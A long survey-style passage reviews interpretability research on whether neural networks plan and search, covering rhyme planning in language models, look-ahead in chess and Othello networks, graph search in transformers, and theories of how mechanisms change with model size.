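Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3, and so disagree with Hanna and Ameisen. They took the second line of each couplet, removed its last word and gave the model the rest without the first line. For example, they used the fragment "And stood for years, enduring every" from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". If the model still supplied a word like "trick", the fragment itself must have led towards the rhyme.

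All the models did this more often than chance. The topic of the couplet might explain part of the result, since a line about sadness could lead to "weep" or "sleep" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. But when the researchers kept the first line, and so the topic, the same and steered the models towards a new sound, the resulting fragments led to that sound about as reliably as the original fragments led to theirs.

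The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, so it still supplied a rhyme and could hide a small contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test detects even weak preparation. But they removed only the last word of the second line, so a model that started preparing the rhyme two or three words before the end would also pass. The "brick" couplet shows how late this can happen. When they steered Gemma 2 9B towards words like "pain", the line still began "And stood for years, enduring", and only its ending changed, from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

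The mechanism they traced in Gemma 2 9B also seems to act late. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly affect word choice near the end of the second line. In four couplets, patching only these two heads reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect of steering. This short-range preparation is compatible with the circuit in Qwen-3 and with that model's features for phrases like "in the night", but it is weaker evidence for a plan that shapes a whole line.

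### Why might Claude plan further ahead?

Size is plausibly part of the answer. Rhyming and steering both improved with size in Qwen-3. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a model end a line with "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, they could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning a specific word may emerge in larger models and might work better in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

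But Claude's size is unknown, and size doesn't predict which open models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Tokenization could matter, since Gemma has a separate token for the line break and the other two families merge it with the comma before it. But tokenization can't explain why the smaller Gemma 3 models differ from the largest one.

Training could also matter. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct earlier words, even if it would have produced worse ones itself. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, whereas in reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model has to continue from whatever it has already written. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better and generally showed stronger signs of planning than their base versions. But the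 Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's couplet experiments were also instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning alone cannot explain the gap between them and Claude. Claude may have had more of the training that encourages planning, but none of these studies tests this.

The tools also differed. Anthropic used a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to several layers, while the Qwen-3 transcoders had about 164,000 features for each layer. The smaller set could lack features for planned words. However, neither Ma and Rui nor Maar and colleagues used transcoders for their main tests, and both still found little use of the line break in Qwen. The models therefore probably do differ in where they keep the rhyme. These tests mostly changed the rhyme sound, so they could have missed a plan for a particular word.

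The choice of examples probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The detailed account of Claude covers one successful couplet, while the Qwen-3 results are averages over many. The Claude couplet also makes planning unusually easy to see, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and the carrot suggests one of them, "rabbit".

Not every model plans when given the same couplet. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave it to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that represented a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to remove that word, change the next word and change the words in between. They found no features that met these conditions. Features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select "habit", and features that promoted the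 word mattered only at the last step.

Their method did find planning when the same model wrote code. In one task, the model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. A feature for the later "2" was already active when the model opened the first bracket. Suppressing it made the model write a recursive function instead, which failed the tests. The lack of planning in the couplet is therefore not simply a failure of the method, although the circuits it examined had to account for only 60 per cent of the model's prediction and could have left something out.

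The figures for Claude and Qwen-3 14B are not directly comparable. Claude's 70 per cent includes every line that ended in the injected word, while Qwen-3 14B's 10 per cent comes from stories and includes only cases where the model also wrote a coherent sentence that adapts to the word. A fairer comparison would inject the same words into Claude and Qwen-3 in the same poems and check how well each line prepares for its ending.

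## Search in networks trained on board games and graphs

When Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme, researchers could not tell whether it compared the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to. Comparisons like this are easier to check for in board games and graph puzzles, where researchers can calculate the right answer and the steps that lead to it. They can then look for those steps inside the network and choose problems that are hard to solve by guessing from surface patterns. The networks in these studies are small and do one task each, so researchers can also retrain some of them with different data or at a different size.

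### Othello: local rules for tracking a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT, a network with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal moves. Researchers had already probed and edited its internal record of the board. In 2024, a group of researchers tried to find out how the network computes this record and uses it to predict a move.

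One rule traced in the network concerns A4, a square on the left edge of the board. A neuron in the second layer becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. This is a reasonable guess, because the new disc has often trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move may instead have trapped discs on a diagonal, and B4 and C4 may still belong to the opponent. The neuron responds anyway, and later layers have to correct the record. The rule also covers only this part of the board, whereas a general procedure would apply the same check to every line.

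The network gets from the record to a move using neurons in its second half that recognise arrangements of discs. There are 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. For 75 per cent of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that responds almost only when that arrangement, or another that allows the same move, is on the board. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 per cent. Switching off a neuron in the last layer raised the probability by an average of 15 per cent, perhaps because the network has to spread its prediction evenly over all the legal moves.

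Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count is a useful clue, since nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves, but it doesn't depend on where the pieces are.

The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT uses a collection of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses an algorithm. In about 0.01 per cent of cases, the move it assigns the highest probability is illegal, a mistake that a simple Othello program would never make. They suggest that its rules handle these rare positions badly, but did not test this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) partly confirms the heuristic explanation, using an automated method. Many neurons follow compact logical rules, and intervening on them changes the network's behaviour predictably. But the network also does more distributed computation that does not reduce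 to such rules.

Some readers of the 2024 work objected that any algorithm would look like a patchwork if a network ran it in parallel. A program can check the squares one after another in a loop, but a network that checks them all at once has a separate set of neurons for each square, even if one short description covers them all. The objection is fairly strong for the neurons that recognise legal moves, because they are almost always right, but weaker for the A4 rule, which is sometimes wrong.

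Othello-GPT's architecture forces it to estimate much of the board from partial information. A game can last 60 moves, and the discs that each move flips depend on the moves before it, but a forward pass has only 8 layers, so the network can't work through a long game one move at a time. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only in the later layers, and the early layers processing the next move have no access to them.

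Search also doesn't help with Othello-GPT's training task, because the moves in the training games are random and looking ahead doesn't make them easier to predict. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that a network can do a rule-governed task with heuristics, but it provides little evidence about whether networks learn to search when searching would help.

### Chess: finding a future move in the network

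Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. The network suggests moves and the program explores where they lead. Training teaches the network to predict which moves the program will favour, so looking ahead would help it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single forward pass. Because it treats each square of the board as a token, researchers can examine what it represents at each square.

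In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 to choose the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, in this case on h6, that spoiled the solution but had little effect on the choice of a much weaker network. The change was therefore unlikely to matter to a simple heuristic. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original one, one square at a time. They measured the effect as a fall in the log odds of the right move, where

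log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and p is the move's probability. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as one would expect. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook arrives two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight goes now.

The pattern held across 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. When the researchers excluded the changed square and those of the first and third moves, the largest effect of any remaining square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

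They also found a head in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Its attention pattern consists of 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the number for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all the others to zero. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and seem to help the network work out what a piece could do after the third move. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

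This is strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not that it usually does. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that the weaker network failed and Leela solved. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. The researchers also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which search would require.

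### Seven moves and two lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, though hardly at all in some. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Cruz thinks the network can't look much further ahead.

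The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. How far ahead a move was mattered less than how the squares of successive moves were related, for instance whether the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. The network therefore reuses one mechanism at different distances. But the mechanism is not fully general, because this head was more important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other positions.

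Cruz then looked for signs that the network compares lines. He selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. If, for example, line A began with a rook move and line B with a bishop move, patching the square of the third move in line B often made the rook move more likely. One would expect this if the network takes account of where both lines lead.

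That goes beyond following a single line but falls short of full search. Cruz did not show how the network generates candidate lines, whether it assigns a value to the positions they reach, or whether it explores promising lines further. He also could not tell whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Unlike a search program, which can look deeper if it has more time, the network has to stop after 15 layers.

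### When caution overrides the solution

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this network can compute a winning move and still play a different one. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, which showed what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

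They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. So the look-ahead mechanism was working, but it did not determine the move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68 per cent.

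Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. To test this, they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

They also checked whether training had rewarded the cautious moves by giving the forgotten puzzles to the search program that generates the training data. On average, the program devoted 93 per cent of its exploration to the right move, so the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. The network probably learned caution from ordinary games and applies it too widely.

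The steering effect is not limited to puzzles where the network overrides a solution it has found. The same change also solved 34 per cent of the general puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. Making the network more aggressive may help in puzzles generally, because they often have an aggressive solution. Still, the probing and patching results show that a heuristic and a more general mechanism can run in parallel and produce different answers. In Claude's answer about Dallas, the shortcut and the two-step route both led to Austin, but in the forgotten chess puzzles the heuristic overrides the correct solution. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an algorithm.

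### Finding a path through a graph

A graph is a set of points connected by lines, and in the experiments below the lines are one-way arrows. The network receives a list of arrows in random order, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Some everyday reasoning has the same form. For example, if every mammal is warm-blooded and every warm-blooded animal can shiver, the first step in proving that Alice the mammal can shiver is to note that she is warm-blooded.

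Researchers can make the task hard to solve without looking ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of latent planning in large language models, uses star-shaped graphs, with several equally long branches leading out from the start. Nothing near the start indicates which branch contains the goal, so a model has to trace the branches internally to choose the right first step, and longer branches require deeper planning.

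Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers from scratch on graph search tasks. They found that the networks could learn to store, for each point, a list of the points connected to it by a path. Each layer merges a point's list with the list of another point at the edge of the first list.

For example, take a graph with two branches, A → B → C → D → E and A → P → Q → R. The start is A and the goal is E. In the version that works backwards from the goal, each point lists the points that lead to it:

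| After layer | List at C | List at D | List at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | C, D | D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E |

In the first layer, each point adds the point directly before it to its list. In the second, E copies D's list, which contains C. In the third, E copies C's list, which already contains A and B. E's list now includes A, so A leads to E. Of the two points after A, B and P, only B is on E's list, so the answer is B. The distance covered can double with each additional layer, so a fourth layer would be enough for a path of eight steps.

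This merging procedure is an algorithm. It also resembles search, since the network works out where several options lead and picks the one that reaches the goal, although the input includes the goal. The researchers checked whether the networks used the procedure by tracing which attention operations affected the answer on 2,000 new graphs. It accounted for almost all the examples in networks trained on suitable data, but not in an untrained network.

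The training data largely determined whether a network learned this procedure. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when the goal was farther away. The researchers then generated graphs in which all distances were equally common and simple clues, such as how many arrows lead to a point, did not reveal the answer. A network with only 6 layers and 16 numbers per vector became almost perfect on these graphs and also did well on the other types.

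A network trained to search up to 12 steps ahead could also search 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further. It had more layers than it needed, so it never had to learn to merge the longest lists available.

### More parameters did not help

Saparov and colleagues then made the graphs larger, training 14 networks at each size with 8 layers and the same training budget. As the graphs grew, fewer of the networks learned the task. In theory, eight layers can handle much longer paths than these graphs contained, so the networks had enough layers to implement the algorithm, but training often failed to produce it.

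To see whether size would solve this, the researchers kept the graphs at a maximum of 31 points and trained networks with widely varying numbers of parameters. The larger networks improved faster at first, but then got stuck at the same mediocre level as the small ones. The time a network then took to reach the full solution had no clear relation to its size. Networks with a design closer to that of current language models gave similar results. The researchers conclude that increasing a model's size is unlikely to be enough for it to learn robust search, though they accept that *much* larger models might learn it.

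This experiment tests the effect of size more directly than any of the chess or Othello studies, because the task and the data stayed the same. But the larger networks only had longer vectors, while the merging algorithm depends mainly on the number of layers. The experiment also included only four networks at each size, and results varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values. It shows that extra width did not make the algorithm easier to find, but it is weaker evidence about networks that are also deeper.

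### Writing out the search

The same study tested whether writing the search out as text helps. In a depth-first search, you follow one path until it ends, go back to the last point with an unexplored branch, and continue from there. The researchers trained networks to name the next point in such a search, given the graph and a correct record of the search so far.

This was easier. Networks with just 3 layers learned the task at every graph size tested, though training took longer on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation, and overall they needed much more computation than the small ones.

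In a second format, the network first chose a visited point with unexplored neighbours, and then named one of those neighbours. On large graphs, it did the first part well and the second badly, and more parameters again made no clear difference. Both experiments tested one step at a time, with a correct record to continue from. A model that has to write the whole search could do worse, because it would also have to recover from its own mistakes.

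### Objective, data, depth and size

The contrast between Othello-GPT and Leela probably comes more from their training objectives than from their size. Leela has about four times as many parameters, but it also learned to imitate a search program, while Othello-GPT learned to list legal moves in random games. The weak chess network that Jenner and colleagues used has only 390,000 parameters and fails the puzzles that Leela solves. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the weak network has a different architecture and the researchers chose the puzzles because Leela solves them and the weak network doesn't.

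Data can matter even when the objective stays the same, because some graphs can be solved without search. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers could tell almost perfectly whether two points in a grid were connected, but did not generalize well on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests this is because a few coordinates can locate each point in a grid, so the network can compare coordinates instead of tracing a path.

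Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain how learning an algorithm can depend on both training data and depth. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points are connected if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its connected points, is at most 3^L. The limit is therefore 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. Training leads to the algorithm if most training graphs are within this limit, but graphs beyond it push the network towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. When the researchers removed graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

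This suggests one way a larger network could replace a heuristic with an algorithm. If most training graphs have a diameter of 20, they are too large for two layers but not for three, so the deeper network should learn the algorithm from the same data from which the shallower one learns a heuristic. Ye and colleagues' result implies this for their simplified model, but their experiment changed the data rather than the depth. Extra width would not have the same effect, which fits the failure of wider networks in Saparov and colleagues' study.

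## What changed with size across the cases, and why

Ye and colleagues' proof suggests that extra depth could lead a network to replace a heuristic with an algorithm. Testing whether something similar happens in language models requires fair comparisons between models of different sizes, and the eight cases vary a lot in how close they come to providing them.

| Case | Models (parameters) | Same method at each size? | What changed | What stayed | Sign of consolidation |
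|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rules | Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) | Yes | Multiplication improved, division got worse | The kinds of rule | None measured |
| Numbers as rotations | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 (6 to 8 billion) | Yes, but the sizes are too close | Nothing attributable to size | The helix | Reuse, in one model |
| Addition in Claude | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model (unpublished) | Yes | Clearer patterns | An estimate plus a last-digit lookup | Reuse, not compared by size |
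| Names, years, pronouns, verbs | Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion) | Yes | Circuits gained components | Types of head; the procedure for names | None |
| Concepts across languages | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model (unpublished) | Yes, with separate transcoders | More shared features | Some sharing in both | Reuse |
| Planning one word ahead | Qwen-3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | Yes | Larger models wrote "an" and "is" when needed | The preference for "a" | Some reuse, task by task |
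| Rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku; Qwen, Gemma and Llama families | Only among the open models | More reliable rhymes in Qwen-3 | Most models take the rhyme from the first line's last word | None shown |
| Search | Graph networks of many widths; one chess and one Othello network | Graph networks only | Faster early progress | The plateau on hard graphs | None |

We can learn something about the effect of size from five comparisons: the Pythia text circuits, planning in Qwen-3, arithmetic in the two Llama 3 models, shared concepts in the two Claude models, and the graph networks. The rest of the evidence mixes size with model family, training or method. For instance, researchers traced the circuit for answer letters only in the largest Chinchilla model, so there is no smaller circuit to compare it with.

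In two of the five cases that compared model sizes, larger models reused features more. The larger Claude model shared more features between languages, and in the larger Qwen-3 models the features for a planned noun also determined the article. But the Pythia circuits grew with model size, Llama 3 70B followed the same kinds of rule as the 8-billion-parameter model, and wider graph networks were no better at finding the search algorithm. None of the eight cases shows a single procedure replacing a patchwork of heuristics as models get larger.

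Larger models may still replace heuristics with algorithms, because few studies could have detected such a change. Only the arithmetic study looked for narrow rules in both a smaller and a much larger model of one family, and it did not report how many rules each contained. The Pythia study by Tigges and colleagues did find one change besides growth. Circuits in larger models tended to keep the same components from one checkpoint to the next, while those in the two smallest models fluctuated more. This stability does not necessarily mean that the larger models' circuits are more general.

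### Adding rarer skills

A model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both by proposing that models learn in indivisible units called quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might carry out an algorithm. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the share of predictions that the k-th one helps with follows a power law:

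p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger can learn ten times as many quanta. The loss above the lowest achievable level is then proportional to n^−α, where n is the number of quanta learned.

Suppose each quantum takes a million parameters. A model with 100 million parameters learns the first 100 quanta, and one with a billion learns the first 1,000. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in six Pythia models. With that value, the 1,000th quantum is useful about a twelfth as often as the 100th, and the 900 extra quanta reduce the remaining loss by only 17 per cent. The model would have to be more than 4,000 times larger to halve the remaining loss.

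The theory predicts that a larger model trained on the same data learns everything the smaller one does, plus some rarer things. It includes no mechanism that would make a network discard an old heuristic.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. The task in each puzzle was to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Wider networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least common. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved at a particular size, but the average loss fell smoothly.

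The pattern was less clear in language, where Pythia's loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of one. The researchers attribute this to several quanta contributing to the same prediction, much as several genes can influence one trait. If so, the model would resemble a patchwork of heuristics that gains rules as it grows. But they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might explain the results more simply. They also don't rule out that scaling completely changes what networks learn. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

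Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learned the same tasks at similar points in training, which they see as support for the theory. All the models saw the same data, so each task was equally common for each model. The growth of the circuits fits the theory less well. If a skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the circuit for names should not need more components in a larger model, especially when the larger model is barely better at the task.

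### Why small models lose rare skills

The quantization model assumes that small networks run out of room, but doesn't describe what happens when one of them encounters a rare task. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this in networks that learned 32 simple tasks at once. Each task depended on several features of the input, and a feature's usefulness was

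utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to the task

The researchers proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. Suppose that a common task makes up 10 per cent of the examples and a rare one 0.25 per cent, and that each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sixth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.1 × 1/36, or 0.0028, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.0025. A network with room for six features would therefore use all six for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one. More training doesn't solve this. In the experiments, the loss stopped improving even when the researchers trained the networks ten times longer.

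They also found that small networks did learn something each time the rare task appeared, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the rare task appeared again. In larger networks, the common tasks soon required few further changes, so what the networks learned from the rare task survived and accumulated.

To test this in language models, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was modular addition, with 100 random tokens standing for the numbers. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half. The tasks' frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches.

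Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. On modular addition, models solved unseen pairs only if they were larger and had seen the task often. Larger models also contained more of the waves that the general solution requires. This is the clearest evidence so far that size alone can determine whether a language model learns a general mechanism. It does not show that an algorithm replaced a heuristic, because the researchers did not trace what the smaller models did instead.

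The researchers also measured how much the gradients (the directions in which training changes the parameters) from ordinary text overlapped with those from the second invented task. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with large swings from batch to batch, and was close to zero in the model with 1 billion. Ordinary text therefore interfered with the task much less in the larger model. The researchers do not claim that this fully explains scaling, and they suggest that making a task more common in the data might teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

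The planning results fit this account. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, especially backward planning. In the Qwen-3 models, forward planning improved before backward planning, as one would expect if the extra preparation in backward planning is a rarer or more complex skill.

### When a general solution costs less

Consolidation needs a different explanation, because a network has to have some reason to stop using rules that already work. One comes from grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples that Nanda and colleagues studied in modular addition. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution wins because it needs less weight. Their networks minimise

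total loss = prediction loss + λ × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, called weight decay. Of two circuits that give equally confident right answers, training strengthens the one that does so with smaller parameters.

A circuit that stores answers needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit handles new examples with no extra weight. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that storing 100 answers takes 1 unit of weight and the general circuit always takes 20. Storing 1,000 answers takes 10 units, which is less than the general circuit needs. Storing 3,000 takes 30 units, so training shifts weight to the general circuit. The critical amount of data is 2,000 examples, where both circuits need the same weight.

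Varma and colleagues tested a surprising consequence of this theory. If a network has learned the general solution and then continues training on only a small part of the data, storing those examples incurs a smaller penalty than the general solution, so the network should go back to storing them. It did, and its accuracy on the other examples fell from perfect to nearly zero. As the theory also predicted, the drop came at the same amount of data whatever the strength of the penalty.

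The theory concerns the amount of data, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of model size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to size by training networks of different widths on modular addition. Networks with 64 numbers in each vector generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while those with 32 needed about 4,000. A larger network may therefore reach a general solution that a smaller one misses when trained on the same data.

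But larger networks can also store more answers, and with little data this can reverse the effect. With only 2,600 training examples, accuracy on unseen sums first rose with width, then fell to zero for networks with 24 to 40 numbers per vector, and partly recovered in larger ones. The smallest networks couldn't store all the examples, so they had to generalize to some extent. The medium-sized ones could store them all and did, so from the smallest to the medium sizes, a larger network was less likely to use a general mechanism.

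Language models have to store many facts while they learn general skills, so the researchers added a second task of memorizing random answers. The networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on modular addition. The researchers think this mixture of tasks could be one reason some abilities appear only in large language models. They inferred the mechanism only from accuracy on unseen sums and did not trace it inside the networks.

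The two accounts differ on what should happen to a smaller model's heuristics in a larger model trained on the same data. If models only accumulate skills, the heuristics should remain and keep their influence. If training favors efficiency, they should lose influence wherever a more efficient mechanism handles the same inputs, given enough data. Shared features across languages fit the efficiency account, since one feature for smallness should be more efficient than a separate one for each language. Claude's shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which persists alongside a more general path, fits the accumulation account better.

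The rule "write *a*" in Qwen-3 adds very little to the weight penalty and gives the right article for most nouns, so weight decay creates hardly any pressure to remove it, even in a model that can plan.

Varma and colleagues also note that their explanation of the sudden switch requires that there be no circuits between pure memorization and the general solution. Arithmetic in language models probably violates this condition. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180, for example, is an intermediate case because it covers many sums that the model may never have seen. Together, such neurons may already predict arithmetic in ordinary text so well that a complete algorithm would reduce the loss very little. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is also incomplete, since grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

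### An explicit carry in a small network

Training conditions can matter a great deal even when size stays the same. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) describes training small Llama-style networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without written working. The networks had 4.8 million parameters, not counting those that represent the tokens. Three networks trained with a space between the digits got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of the answers completely right, while one trained without the spaces got 1 per cent.

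A language model predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces between digits, that position holds the previous digit, so the network has to represent one digit and compute the next in the same place. A space holds no digit, so its position is free for the calculation. The researchers consider this explanation plausible, but the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and may help it align the columns.

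At these positions they found the carry that long multiplication needs. Each digit of the answer is

digit = (column sum + incoming carry) mod 10

If the products in a column add up to 47, an incoming carry of 10 makes the total 57 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 makes the total 52 and the digit 2. In the network, the carry determined a position on a ring, much like the dials for numbers in GPT-J. The researchers took pairs of problems with closely matched column sums but different carries, and copied the activations at the space from one problem to the other. For one of the middle columns, copying them after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one implied by the other carry in 84 per cent of cases.

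Because the column sums matched, the copied activations could contain the total, 52, instead of the carry. It is also unknown how the network computes the carry, so many small rules could still produce it. But the network holds an intermediate result that researchers did not find in Llama 3 8B, which is well over a thousand times larger. Satariyan and colleagues see no contradiction, because the pretrained models never had a format that gave the carry its own position. Their network also learned only multiplication, from a million problems chosen so that those with many carries were common.

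The experiment used only one network size, so a larger network might succeed without the spaces. Still, the difference between 1 and 89 per cent is much larger than any effect of size in the arithmetic cases, although the result without spaces comes from a single run.

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) gives another example of the influence of data. The researchers trained transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence. In the first, hidden variables influenced distant parts of a sequence, as the topic of a text does, while in the second, each token depended only on the few before it. Induction heads and backup mechanisms, which also emerge in language models, emerged only with the first kind.

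### What researchers can compare across sizes

Researchers need a criterion for deciding whether two models use the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several, including what a component does, when it appears in training, where it sits in the network and how it interacts with other components. He applied some of them to attention heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. He examined nine versions of each size, which differed in their random starting values.

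These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all four sizes, but slightly earlier in the larger models, where they also became stronger. Their position in the network varied between versions of the same size, and even more between sizes. Whether the models have the same heads therefore depends on the criterion used. Most of the size comparisons in the table used a single trained model at each size, so we can't tell from them how much of a difference is due to chance.

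Researchers also find the features they can name more easily than the ones they can't. Nikankin and colleagues labelled one neuron in layer 30 with two rules, "the result is 5" and "the result is between 4 and 6". The list of tokens it promotes most starts with "5", "005" and "05", but continues with 948, 891 and 349, which neither rule explains. The labels describe only the part of the neuron's behaviour that makes sense to people. If larger models rely more on patterns without a simple name, researchers will keep finding the familiar rules in them and miss what has changed, whether the new patterns are heuristics or algorithms.

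The evidence from Claude has a similar bias. Lindsey and colleagues could explain about a quarter of the prompts they tried, probably those where a few strong features largely determine the output. Their method would be more likely to fail on a prompt that Claude handles by adding up thousands of weak contributions, so the published examples may make Claude's mechanisms look more orderly than they usually are. The bias could also differ between models. If the method succeeds on different prompts in a small model and a large one, differences between the explained examples could be partly due to the prompts rather than model size.

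The available tools limit which model sizes researchers can study. Hanna and Ameisen point out that few transcoders for large models are public. If consolidation begins only in much larger models, researchers could not have seen it in the Qwen-3 or Pythia series.

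## From narrow tasks to general search and planning

Anyone who concludes from these cases that much larger language models will run a general search has to take four steps:

1. On tasks with short answers, mechanisms become more general as models grow.
2. This continues at sizes that nobody has examined yet.
3. It also holds on open-ended tasks, such as writing a program.
4. The result is one search process that the model uses for all these tasks.

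The planning results in Qwen-3 are the best evidence of growing generality on short answers, but the circuits for arithmetic and names did not follow the same pattern. There is hardly any evidence from larger open models. The Qwen-3 circuits cover a 23-fold range of model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. Testing larger models on the article task would reveal little, because a model that always picks the right article cannot improve further.

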